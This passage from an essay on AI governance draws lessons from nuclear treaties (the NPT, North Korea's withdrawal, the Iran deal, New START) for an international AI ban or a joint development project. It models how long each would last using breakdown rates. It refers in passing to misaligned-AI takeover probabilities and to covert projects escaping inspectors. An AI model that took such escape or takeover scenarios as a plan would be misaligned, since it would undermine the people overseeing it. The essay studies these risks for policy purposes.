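| 60% | Iran's most enriched uranium in 2025 | 98% |

### From 25 years to no end date

The negotiators gave the treaty a first term of 25 years because, in the 1960s, Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up the bomb for ever before they had seen how the treaty worked. A conference would then have to extend it, and would decide by majority vote whether to do so indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

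When that conference met in 1995, many developing countries were unhappy with how little the five nuclear powers had disarmed. Kimball and Rydell (2020) write in *The NPT in 1995* that these countries feared an indefinite extension would let the five keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to tougher reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals. The delegates adopted the whole package without a vote, since everyone could see that a majority supported indefinite extension.

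The goals are in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*. Fissile material, in the second row below, means the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed to make a nuclear bomb.

| Promise in 1995 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | Countries finished it on time, but it has never taken effect |
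| Start talks at once on a ban on making fissile material for weapons | Serious negotiations have never begun |
| Make systematic efforts to reduce nuclear weapons | The world total has fallen from roughly 40,000 to 12,000, but China is expanding its arsenal |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists, and Israel remains outside the treaty |

The promise about the Middle East mattered most to Arab governments, who say they agreed to the extension because of it, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East*. The Acronym Institute describes the package as "politically binding", which is weaker than a legal obligation. The countries without nuclear weapons used their one chance to bargain over the treaty's future to get promises they could not enforce.

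That was a poor deal for them, but it probably helped the treaty survive. If the conference had chosen another 25-year term, the parties would have faced the same decision in 2020, with most of the 1995 promises unkept and relations between the major powers much worse. An AI agreement with a fixed first term would give its weaker members similar leverage. They would be wise to ask for concessions that are delivered before they vote on extending it.

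### India's reactor

India never joined the treaty, so it broke no treaty obligation when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a civilian research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s, before the treaty existed. The United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and the suppliers did not insist on inspections. The reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had built a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

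India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and insisted that it had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible than it sounds, because American and Soviet engineers were then studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals or release natural gas. Article V of the nonproliferation treaty also promises members the benefits of peaceful explosions. As with biological weapons, a rule based on purpose let a government claim that its purpose was innocent.

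Canada cut off nuclear cooperation. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. This reduced access to civilian nuclear technology without ending it, and many developing countries resented the limits as a breach of Article IV.

In 1995, members of the Nonproliferation Treaty agreed that any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state should accept inspections of all its nuclear material before it could get new supplies. India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Kimball and Rydell write that many suppliers ignored the 1995 principle after the United States began an initiative in 2005 to expand nuclear trade with India. India therefore kept its weapons and also got the civilian trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get. Members of a joint AI project would face the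 same temptation to do business with a powerful outsider that built its own advanced AI.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. The treaty allows 18 months to put an inspection agreement into effect, but North Korea took more than six years. In the meantime, it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon that was well suited to making plutonium.

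When inspectors arrived in 1992, North Korea told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples they took from the plant showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected held waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the required three months were up.

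Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, and an international consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less convenient for making bombs. The project fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, effective the next day. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) explains that North Korea argued its 1993 notice still counted, so it did not have to give another. That February, the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for continued violations. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the total of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The country tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

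Within months of arriving in North Korea, inspectors caught its secretive government lying about small quantities of plutonium. They did much better than Western intelligence did with Soviet biological weapons. Their discovery gave other countries about 14 years of warning before North Korea's first nuclear test, but those countries had no response they were willing to use. North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

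North Korea also kept its reactor, its plutonium and its experts when it left the treaty. The MIRI draft's year of notice is meant to prevent this, but the other countries had more than a year's notice with North Korea and did not use force.

### Iran and limits that expire

Iran was an original member of the treaty and is still in it. In the 1980s it began secret work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. An exile group exposed its main enrichment plant in 2002. Iran replied that Article IV entitled it to enrich. It probably had that right, but it had hidden much of the work from inspectors, and Western governments doubted its motives. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA and Western nations believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies ever seeking the bomb.

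The centrifuges came indirectly from a joint project. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a shared enrichment company, Urenco, in the early 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of Urenco's owners broke the agreement, but one employee with access to the designs was enough to help at least one country get the bomb. Stolen model weights would help a thief more than centrifuge designs, because the weights are a finished product, while turning designs into working centrifuges takes years of engineering.

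In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept tighter limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal aimed to give other countries a longer response window by increasing the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. But most of the limits had end dates.

| Term of the 2015 deal | Length | Planned end |
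|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of working centrifuges | 10 years | 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, with a stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore | 25 years | 2041 |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date | – |

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%.

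Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department under Trump, calls the deal foolish in *A Time of Strategic Flux in the Middle East* (2026) because it would eventually have let Iran build up a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says the deal was effective and verifiable, and treats the American exit as a warning against dropping such agreements without a workable alternative. Ford does agree, though, that the exit let Iran build up its stock earlier than the deal would have allowed. If everyone had kept to the deal, its 3.67% limit on enrichment would still have more than four years to run.

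Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. By the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. The IAEA has been unable to check on that uranium since the first attack.

### Where Iran stands now

The second war ended in June 2026 with a memorandum that gave Iran and the United States 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). No agreement followed. In November, Trump said the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*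 (2026). Iran's security chief has repeated that the country's enriched uranium will not leave Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The bombing damaged the plants but ended inspections of them. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency told its members in November 2026 that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has also seen regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium.

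Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" over inspectors' access, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It also worries about what would happen to the information from inspections, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear programme. Both positions are understandable, and neither side has an obvious reason to move first.

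Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. In September a member of parliament submitted an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that membership now brings Iran only harm. A colleague on the national security committee replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could be harmful. In late November the committee's chair said parliament would pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided on one, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), a Russian report.

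Like the Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention, Iran has little reason to leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Membership constrains it little while it keeps inspectors away from the most important sites, and leaving would invite another attack.

Iran was also the main reason the treaty's members agreed on nothing at their spring 2026 review conference. The United States insisted that the final document rule out an Iranian bomb. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text up for adoption. He asked for agreement on improving the review process instead, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*,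 2026).

It was the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the Middle East zone, one of the promises of 1995, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. In 2026 the five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The members will try again in 2031, and the treaty stays in force in the meantime because an indefinite treaty doesn't need new agreement among its members to continue.

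### Whether civilian programmes lead to weapons

India, North Korea and Iran are the best-known cases, so they may make an outlet seem more likely to lead to a bomb than it is. Political scientists have tried to measure the risk across all countries.

*Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 paper by Matthew Fuhrmann, makes the best-known case for worrying that civilian nuclear help spreads weapons. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries year by year, Fuhrmann found that those receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The effect was strongest for countries that faced military threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. Leaders who receive civilian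 help are more willing to try to build a bomb because the help makes it cheaper and more likely to work.

Nicholas Miller found much less cause for concern in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller compared countries that were running or building nuclear power plants between 1954 and 2000 with countries that weren't. Those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Only five countries began pursuing the bomb after starting an energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only India and Pakistan have built it.

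Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country more capable of building weapons. But the programme also attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, so a secret weapons effort is more likely to be discovered. And a country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. Miller thinks these political effects roughly cancel out the technical one.

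The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for help with research and training, while Miller counted power programmes. Research reactors have been more dangerous than power reactors. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, and the small reactor at Yongbyon could never have supplied much electricity.

Weapons programmes are also so rare that the risk can stay small even after a large increase. If a country without civilian nuclear help had a hypothetical 0.1% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and help tripled this to 0.3%, its chance over 50 years would rise from about 5% to about 14%. It would then be true both that assistance is dangerous, as Fuhrmann argues, and that most countries that get it never try to build a bomb, as Miller argues.

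Small numbers limit both studies, since only about 15 or 20 countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the effect Fuhrmann attributes to civilian assistance may instead come from wanting the bomb, because a government that already wants one has a reason to seek all the civilian help it can get.

In a 2015 study of nuclear latency, Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that 31 countries had built enrichment or reprocessing facilities between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and about two-thirds did not. Japan is the most striking example of a country that did not. It has been able to build a bomb for decades, and it has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, enough for about 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each.

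For AI, Miller's argument is the more useful of the two, because it concerns things a designer could control. An outlet is safer if the people running it are easy to watch and depend on things that other countries can take away. Plan A's published logs and foreign data centres give it both features. But the countries Miller studied depended on foreign suppliers for years, and nobody could build a bomb in the weeks before sanctions began to hurt. A country that expected to win an AI race within weeks would have little reason to care about losing its supply of chips next year.

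### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. When governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed nations within 20 years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Nine nations have nuclear weapons today: the original five, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

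The countries that most wanted a bomb tended not to join the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Many of the countries that did join had no prospect of building a bomb and little wish to. The gap between nine and 25, which supporters often credit to the treaty, is therefore better evidence that the forecasts were too high than that the treaty worked.

American alliances probably explain much of this restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, and all had frightening neighbours, but the United States promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It also threatened to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s South Korea was secretly planning a weapon and had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It cancelled the purchase after American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the alliance and the financing of its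 power reactors. Taiwan gave up a similar effort after an official in its programme defected to the United States in 1988 and American officials got it to shut down its research reactor.

Cost put off some other countries. Sweden spent years on a weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s, then decided the money would be better spent on conventional forces. But cost does not stop a determined government, since Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs while very poor.

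The treaty still helped in ways that are hard to measure. It gave the United States a legal reason for pressure that might otherwise have looked like bullying, and it gave inspectors a right to be in places such as Yongbyon. It also reassured countries that might have built a bomb because a neighbouring rival seemed about to, since they could see that inspectors were visiting the rival's plants. I would not credit reactors with much of this, because only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants. More than four-fifths of the treaty's members have stayed in without ever receiving nuclear power, the main benefit of the outlet.

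Some of these supports are weakening. Ford thinks the United States is moving from opposing the spread of nuclear weapons in general to judging it case by case, and that frightened allies might build their own weapons as American protection becomes less certain. Saudi Arabia has said it will match any Iranian bomb, and in 2025 it signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. If several allies did build weapons in the 2030s, that would be good evidence that alliances had done more than the treaty to prevent proliferation.

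An AI ban couldn't rely on security guarantees of this kind. The United States could offer its allies nuclear protection because it kept its own weapons. Under a universal ban, no country would have a superintelligence to protect others with.

### New START's fixed term

New START expired at the end of a fixed term, which the nonproliferation treaty cannot do. It took effect in February 2011 and capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its term was ten years, with a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. After that, they could keep the limits legally binding only by negotiating a new treaty.

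The United States and Russia did not negotiate a successor to New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped admitting American inspectors, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no agreed limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in over 50 years, according to Chatham House. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits informally, but without inspections or data exchanges. Many American officials did not want another treaty that left out China, whose arsenal had grown from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

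New START had a fixed term, so the two governments could let it end by doing nothing. Iran's leaders would have to explain to the UN Security Council what extraordinary events had forced them to leave the nonproliferation treaty, and then deal with the reaction. An indefinite treaty stays in force if governments do nothing, which is a considerable advantage for an AI agreement that has to survive several changes of government.

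The fixed term had some merit. Each side accepted tight limits partly because it knew they would end, and neither would probably have agreed in 2010 to a permanent limit of 1,550 warheads while China was free to build. A government may likewise find it easier to sign a ten-year AI agreement than a permanent one. But it would take a large risk by assuming that relations would be good enough to renew the agreement when it expired.

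### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nonproliferation treaty gave countries an outlet by allowing them to build civilian reactors. A reactor can supply a weapons programme, but it is not itself a weapon. A joint AI project such as MAGIC would develop more capable versions of the AI that the ban forbids, which is like permitting an international laboratory to develop nuclear bombs. The record of reactors therefore probably understates how dangerous an AI outlet could be.

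Because the treaty exempts five countries, it is weak evidence about whether great powers would accept a ban on themselves. The strongest countries gave up almost nothing under it, and they have spent decades helping to enforce it on everyone else. The MIRI draft and Plan A both put their heaviest restrictions on the United States and China, which lead in AI, but this might cause less resentment among other countries than the nuclear powers' privileges have.

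Fissile material is also much easier to track than software. Plutonium and uranium can be weighed and give off radiation, and a kilogram moved elsewhere is missing from where it was, whereas copying model weights leaves the original in place. Chips are more like uranium, which is why both AI proposals concentrate on them. The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a country could turn material into a bomb, so inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. But this tracking depends on access. Inspectors knew the quantity of the 440.9 kg in Iran to within a few hundred grams, then lost track of it in a single day when they lost access.

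Nuclear programmes also gave the rest of the world a long time to react.

| Period | Time taken |
|---|---|
| India's reactor starts up to India's first test | 14 years |
| Inspectors catch North Korea's false declaration to its first test | 14 years |
| North Korea leaves the treaty to its first test | Almost 4 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant becomes public to the end of 2026 | 24 years, with no test |

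Gan's follower, by comparison, needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause and less than six months once the pause has lasted two years. Diplomats took 20 months to negotiate the 2015 deal with Iran after agreeing on an interim freeze.

Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have built bombs and kept them, and South Africa built some and gave them up. Most people reasonably call the treaty a success, because nuclear deterrence has so far kept working as each new country got the bomb. But if a single unauthorised superintelligence would be a catastrophe, an AI ban with the same record would have failed in its fifth year, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

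## How long each might last, and which terms change the answer

Most published estimates of how long an AI slowdown would last come from Plan A. It puts the chance that the slowdown collapses or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%, or roughly 48% in the version Friedman cites. Both figures assume that governments have already signed a deal, and individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

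One of the plan's authors estimates a 35% to 40% risk that the deal fails within five years, with wide error bars. About half of that risk is the deal dissolving, and the other half is the deal surviving on paper but becoming much less effective. The Biological Weapons Convention failed in the second way when the Soviet Union built its biological weapons arsenal.

The team counts covert projects separately. The 20% estimate mentioned earlier is the chance that a covert project seriously threatens the deal within ten years. In the comments below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimated a narrower risk, giving about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The contributor who gave the 20% estimate thinks a covert project would be slightly worse than a broken deal, but not by enough to make it the bigger worry.

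All these figures are judgements, and the history of arms control is compatible with very different ones. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander contrasts the START treaties, which lasted a few decades, with the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years. An agreement with an even chance of lasting 30 years has a 2.3% chance of failing each year, compared with 29% for one with an even chance of lasting two years.

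### Why one author ranks a shutdown below Plan A

The author who gave the five-year estimate thinks either kind of deal could easily collapse, and so wants any deal to achieve as much as possible first. If Plan A broke down after three years, its AIs would already have done useful alignment research and helped people make better decisions. A shutdown that broke down then would have gained three years but produced much less research. The author would still choose a shutdown over a race.

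The author also guesses that a shutdown would be more likely to fail than a joint project, because better AI could help develop technology that keeps a deal stable. The guess is tentative because AI progress could also destabilise the deal. If breakdown were very unlikely, the author would rate the two plans about equal and might prefer the shutdown, which is simpler and leaves less room for a fatal misjudgement about how fast to develop AI.

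People who prefer a shutdown replied that its simplicity would help it last. "Don't train new models" is an obvious place to stop, while Plan A needs regulators to keep making fine judgements about what is safe. One of them also doubted that AI would speed up the most important alignment research. If it wouldn't, Plan A would carry the extra risk without finishing any sooner.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more worried about how long the work will take. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that could last for decades but that leaders could end early if things went well. A reader who agreed with much of their paper complained that it doesn't clearly distinguish needing decades from possibly needing them.

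Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a ban to last for ever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to make AI eventually, or somebody would get round the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to develop biotechnology that makes people far more intelligent, and leave superintelligence to those people. If that meant editing embryos, and the technique took 20 years to develop, the ban might have to last about 40 years so that the first children could grow up and become researchers.

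### What a 50% chance over ten years implies

If an agreement's breakdown rate, *h*, is constant, its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*ht*). An agreement with a 50% chance of lasting ten years has an *h* of about 0.069, which means a 6.7% chance of breaking down in any given year. It has a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30.

If a ban needs to last 30 years and an outlet needs to last ten, the ban has a 12.5% chance of succeeding and the outlet has a 50% chance of holding. The outlet also carries a risk, *r*, that the permitted work causes a catastrophe even though the deal holds, so its chance of succeeding is 50% × (1 − *r*). This is higher than the ban's chance as long as *r* is below 75%.

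That result depends on assuming that both arrangements break down at the same rate. If the ban had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. That is higher than the outlet's chance, even if the permitted work is perfectly safe.

| Ban's chance of breaking down each year | Chance it lasts 30 years | The outlet does better if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
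| 6.7% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 4% | 29% | 41% |
| 3% | 40% | 20% |
| 2% | 55% | Never |

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either breakdown rate or knows how long either arrangement would need to last. But the table shows where the disagreement lies. For example, someone who thinks *r* is 10% should prefer the ban only if its yearly chance of breaking down is below about 2.6%.

Two arms treaties suggest that such a low rate isn't absurd, at least if a treaty only has to stay in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles from 1988. Neither had an end date, and each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew. But the Soviet Union admitted breaking the first by building a large radar in Siberia, and the United States spent years accusing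 Russia of breaking the second before leaving it.

A ban's breakdown rate also has to include breakdowns caused by covert projects. A 20% chance of such a breakdown over ten years adds about 2.2% a year. If that applied equally to both arrangements, the chance of success for the ban with a 2% annual breakdown rate would fall from 55% to 28%, while an outlet with *r* at 10% would succeed 36% of the time, again more often than the ban. However, a covert project would probably learn less under a ban.

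The same arithmetic can account for MIRI's point about uncertainty. Suppose alignment under a ban is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 40 years. The table compares a ban that can last as long as necessary with one that must end after ten years.

| Ban's chance of breaking down each year | Succeeds if it can continue | Succeeds if it must end after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 27% | 17% |
| 2% | 64% | 27% |

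Permission to continue is valuable at either rate, but much more valuable if the ban is likely to last long enough for the permission to be used.

### If alignment is harder than expected

If alignment is harder, both arrangements would probably have to last longer, which hurts the ban more because it already needed to last longer. The outlet's own work would probably also be more dangerous, which doesn't affect the ban. The next table separates the two effects, keeping the outlet's yearly chance of breaking down at 6.7%.

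| Assumption | Ban at 6.7% a year | Ban at 2% a year | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban needs 30 years, outlet needs 10, *r* is 10% | 12.5% | 55% | 45% |
| Both take twice as long | 1.6% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Times unchanged, but *r* is 90% | 12.5% | 55% | 5% |
| Both take twice as long and *r* is 60% | 1.6% | 30% | 10% |

Whether the difficulty of alignment favours a ban depends on why alignment is hard. It favours a ban if people working with AIs would settle on wrong answers and act on them, as Soares describes, and an outlet if alignment mainly needs a lot of work that AIs can do safely. If AIs can't speed up the work, the outlet takes as long as the ban and still carries its extra risk.

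### When a deal collapses

So far a collapse has counted as a complete failure, but Eli Lifland and his Plan A coauthors don't think it would be one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide for business readers, reports that Lifland gives the world a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt Plan A. Individual estimates within the group range from 70% to 81%.

These figures are well above the chance that the deal lasts ten years, so the authors must expect many broken deals to turn out tolerably. If deals that held avoided a takeover 90% of the time, broken ones would have to avoid it about 54% of the time to give 72% overall. That is roughly double Lifland's 25% for an all-out race. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers.

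If a collapse only returned the world to that race, with a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover, the gap in the original comparison would narrow. The outlet with *r* at 10% would rise from 45% to 58%, and the ban from 12.5% to 34%. A ban with a 2% yearly chance of breaking down would reach 66%.

A broken Plan A would probably leave behind better alignment research than a broken ban, but also far more chips. If those chips made every collapse fatal, the outlet in this example would still be ahead of the 6.7% ban, at 45% against 34%, but well behind the 2% ban.

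### Whether an agreement gets sturdier with age

The breakdown rate is probably not constant, although assuming so is convenient. The Plan A estimates imply that it falls. A failure chance of about 37.5% in the first five years and 50% over ten works out to a yearly chance of about 9% over the first five years and a little over 4% over the next five. That would make sense if most of the danger came early, when inspectors were still learning their job and a new government might reject its predecessor's deal.

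Hamamoto summarises an account of a shutdown in which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and talent leaves the field. Such a taboo would strengthen with time. But the same shutdown would also face more efficient algorithms and growing impatience, and in Gan's model the response window shrinks within months.

Uncertainty about the breakdown rate also matters. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 2% yearly chance of breaking down, or fragile, with a 15% chance. Most fragile deals would fail in the first decade, so a deal that lasted ten years would probably be sturdy.

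| Yearly chance of breaking down | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6.7% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 9% for five years, then 4.4% | 50% | 20% |
| Either 2% or 15%, equally likely | 51% | 28% |
| 4% at first, rising by 0.6 points a year | 50% | 2% |

All four rows match the team's ten-year estimate, but the chance of lasting 30 years ranges from 2% to 28% across them. A ten-year estimate is therefore reasonable evidence about Plan A but very poor evidence about a ban meant to last decades.

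### Fixed terms

Governments can also change the breakdown rate by choosing different terms. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments limit how long a treaty lasts when they can't predict how its benefits will be divided, so that they can renegotiate after seeing how it works. Her main case is the nonproliferation treaty, which was initially set to last 25 years. Renegotiation is less useful when members can't tell which results come from the agreement and which from something else.

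By that reasoning, a fixed term suits a joint project like Plan A better than a ban. Plan A's members could see how much their economies had grown and what alignment researchers had found, while members of a successful ban would struggle to tell whether it had achieved anything.

An outlet might also finish within a single term. Suppose a ten-year term persuades governments to wait for the end instead of leaving, which cuts the yearly chance of breakdown to 4%. An outlet that needs ten years would then have a 66% chance of lasting that long, up from 50%. A ban that needs 30 years would have to be renewed twice, and each renewal would need a 65% chance of success just to match the ban's earlier 12.5% chance of lasting.

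Koremenos explains why governments choose fixed terms, but doesn't show that treaties with fixed terms last longer. Simply comparing how long treaties last with and without fixed terms could mislead, because governments may use short terms for the agreements they trust least.

The rule for what happens if governments can't agree probably matters more than the length of the term, judging by the nonproliferation treaty and New START. An AI agreement could have regular terms that renew automatically unless both the United States and China object. That would give each country a date for demanding changes without letting one missed deadline end the agreement. A limit that expires on a known date, as most limits on Iran's nuclear program would have, gives a patient government a reason to comply while preparing for the limit to end.

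### Conditions for lifting a ban

A ban with a credible path to ending might keep an impatient member in longer, since the member would eventually get what it wants by waiting. MIRI's suggested conditions offer such a path, but they leave so much to judgement that a member could still leave in a dispute over them, as Japan left the whaling commission. Members could reduce that risk by choosing the tests and the judges when they sign the agreement, before anyone has a particular system to approve. The judges would still need the power to declare the tests obsolete.

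A ban could also permit a little more at each stage instead of lifting every restriction at once. A member would then lose one step over a small disagreement, rather than the whole future of AI.

Both camps want the ban to end. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a permanent one a poor choice, even if humanity could sustain it. The Plan A author who compared the plans thinks humanity should aim for superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years even under a very stable shutdown, partly because pandemics and nuclear war remain dangerous in the meantime. Alexander likewise thinks that, given those dangers, a delay of decades is justified but not one of centuries.

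### Limits that can change

A ban that sets a limit in FLOP also needs a way to tighten that limit. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has one of the best. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even countries that voted against it. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their production of the main chemicals. By 1992, the members had agreed that rich countries would end almost all of that production by 1996.

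The protocol had the advantage that companies found affordable substitutes. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. They could instead write a schedule into the agreement that cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year unless both agreed to stop. In five years, MIRI's upper limit would fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A government that disliked a cut could no longer block it by doing nothing. But the schedule would soon outlaw training runs that are now legal and useful, so it would protect the ban's purpose but increase the pressure to leave.

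Friedman would start with a narrower agreement than Plan A, with limited inspections, concessions that countries can reverse, outside help with disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Governments would be more likely to sign it, and a broken promise would do less damage. But it could last for 50 years without preventing superintelligence. It makes most sense as a first stage, while AI is still far from the level at which one violation would be decisive.

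### How easily members can leave

Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945 in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). He sees the right to leave as a kind of insurance that makes governments more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. But if leaving is too easy, their promises mean little. Governments can also use the threat of leaving to win changes, which may help an agreement adapt.

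The United States gave six months' notice before leaving each of the two missile treaties. That was enough, because building a national missile defence or a new force of missiles takes years. A breakout could take less than the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, so notice protects the other members only if the departing country's chips stay under inspection until the notice period ends. Notice gives no protection against a country that never announces its departure.

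Heavy penalties for leaving can also lead a government to stay and cheat, or to stay and shut the inspectors out, as Iran has. For an AI ban, open withdrawal is usually less dangerous than secret cheating, since the other members at least know they need to respond. So the penalty for leaving openly should be clearly smaller than the penalty for getting caught cheating. For instance, members could let a departing country keep its legal AI services if it gave up its large clusters.

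### Turning a ban into a joint project

Members could also start with a ban and move to a joint project later, as the MIRI draft allows. The Plan A author's preferred kind of shutdown is similar. It would halt AI development for at least three to five years, then resume it at a slower pace than Plan A, which starts with a pause of about a year. One supporter of a shutdown thinks it would take several years to break the AI companies' momentum and get people to treat each new model as a dangerous undertaking.

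Waiting first isn't necessarily better. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, and after ten years it becomes a project like the outlet in the earlier example.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Start the project at once: 10 years, *r* is 10% | 45% |
| Ban for 10 years, then the same project | 37% |
| Ban for 10 years, then a 5-year project with *r* at 5% | 55% |

The ban is worth its own risk of collapse only if it makes the later project quicker or safer. It could do that if researchers used the time to improve inspections and understand existing models better. If they mostly waited, the delay would do more harm than good.

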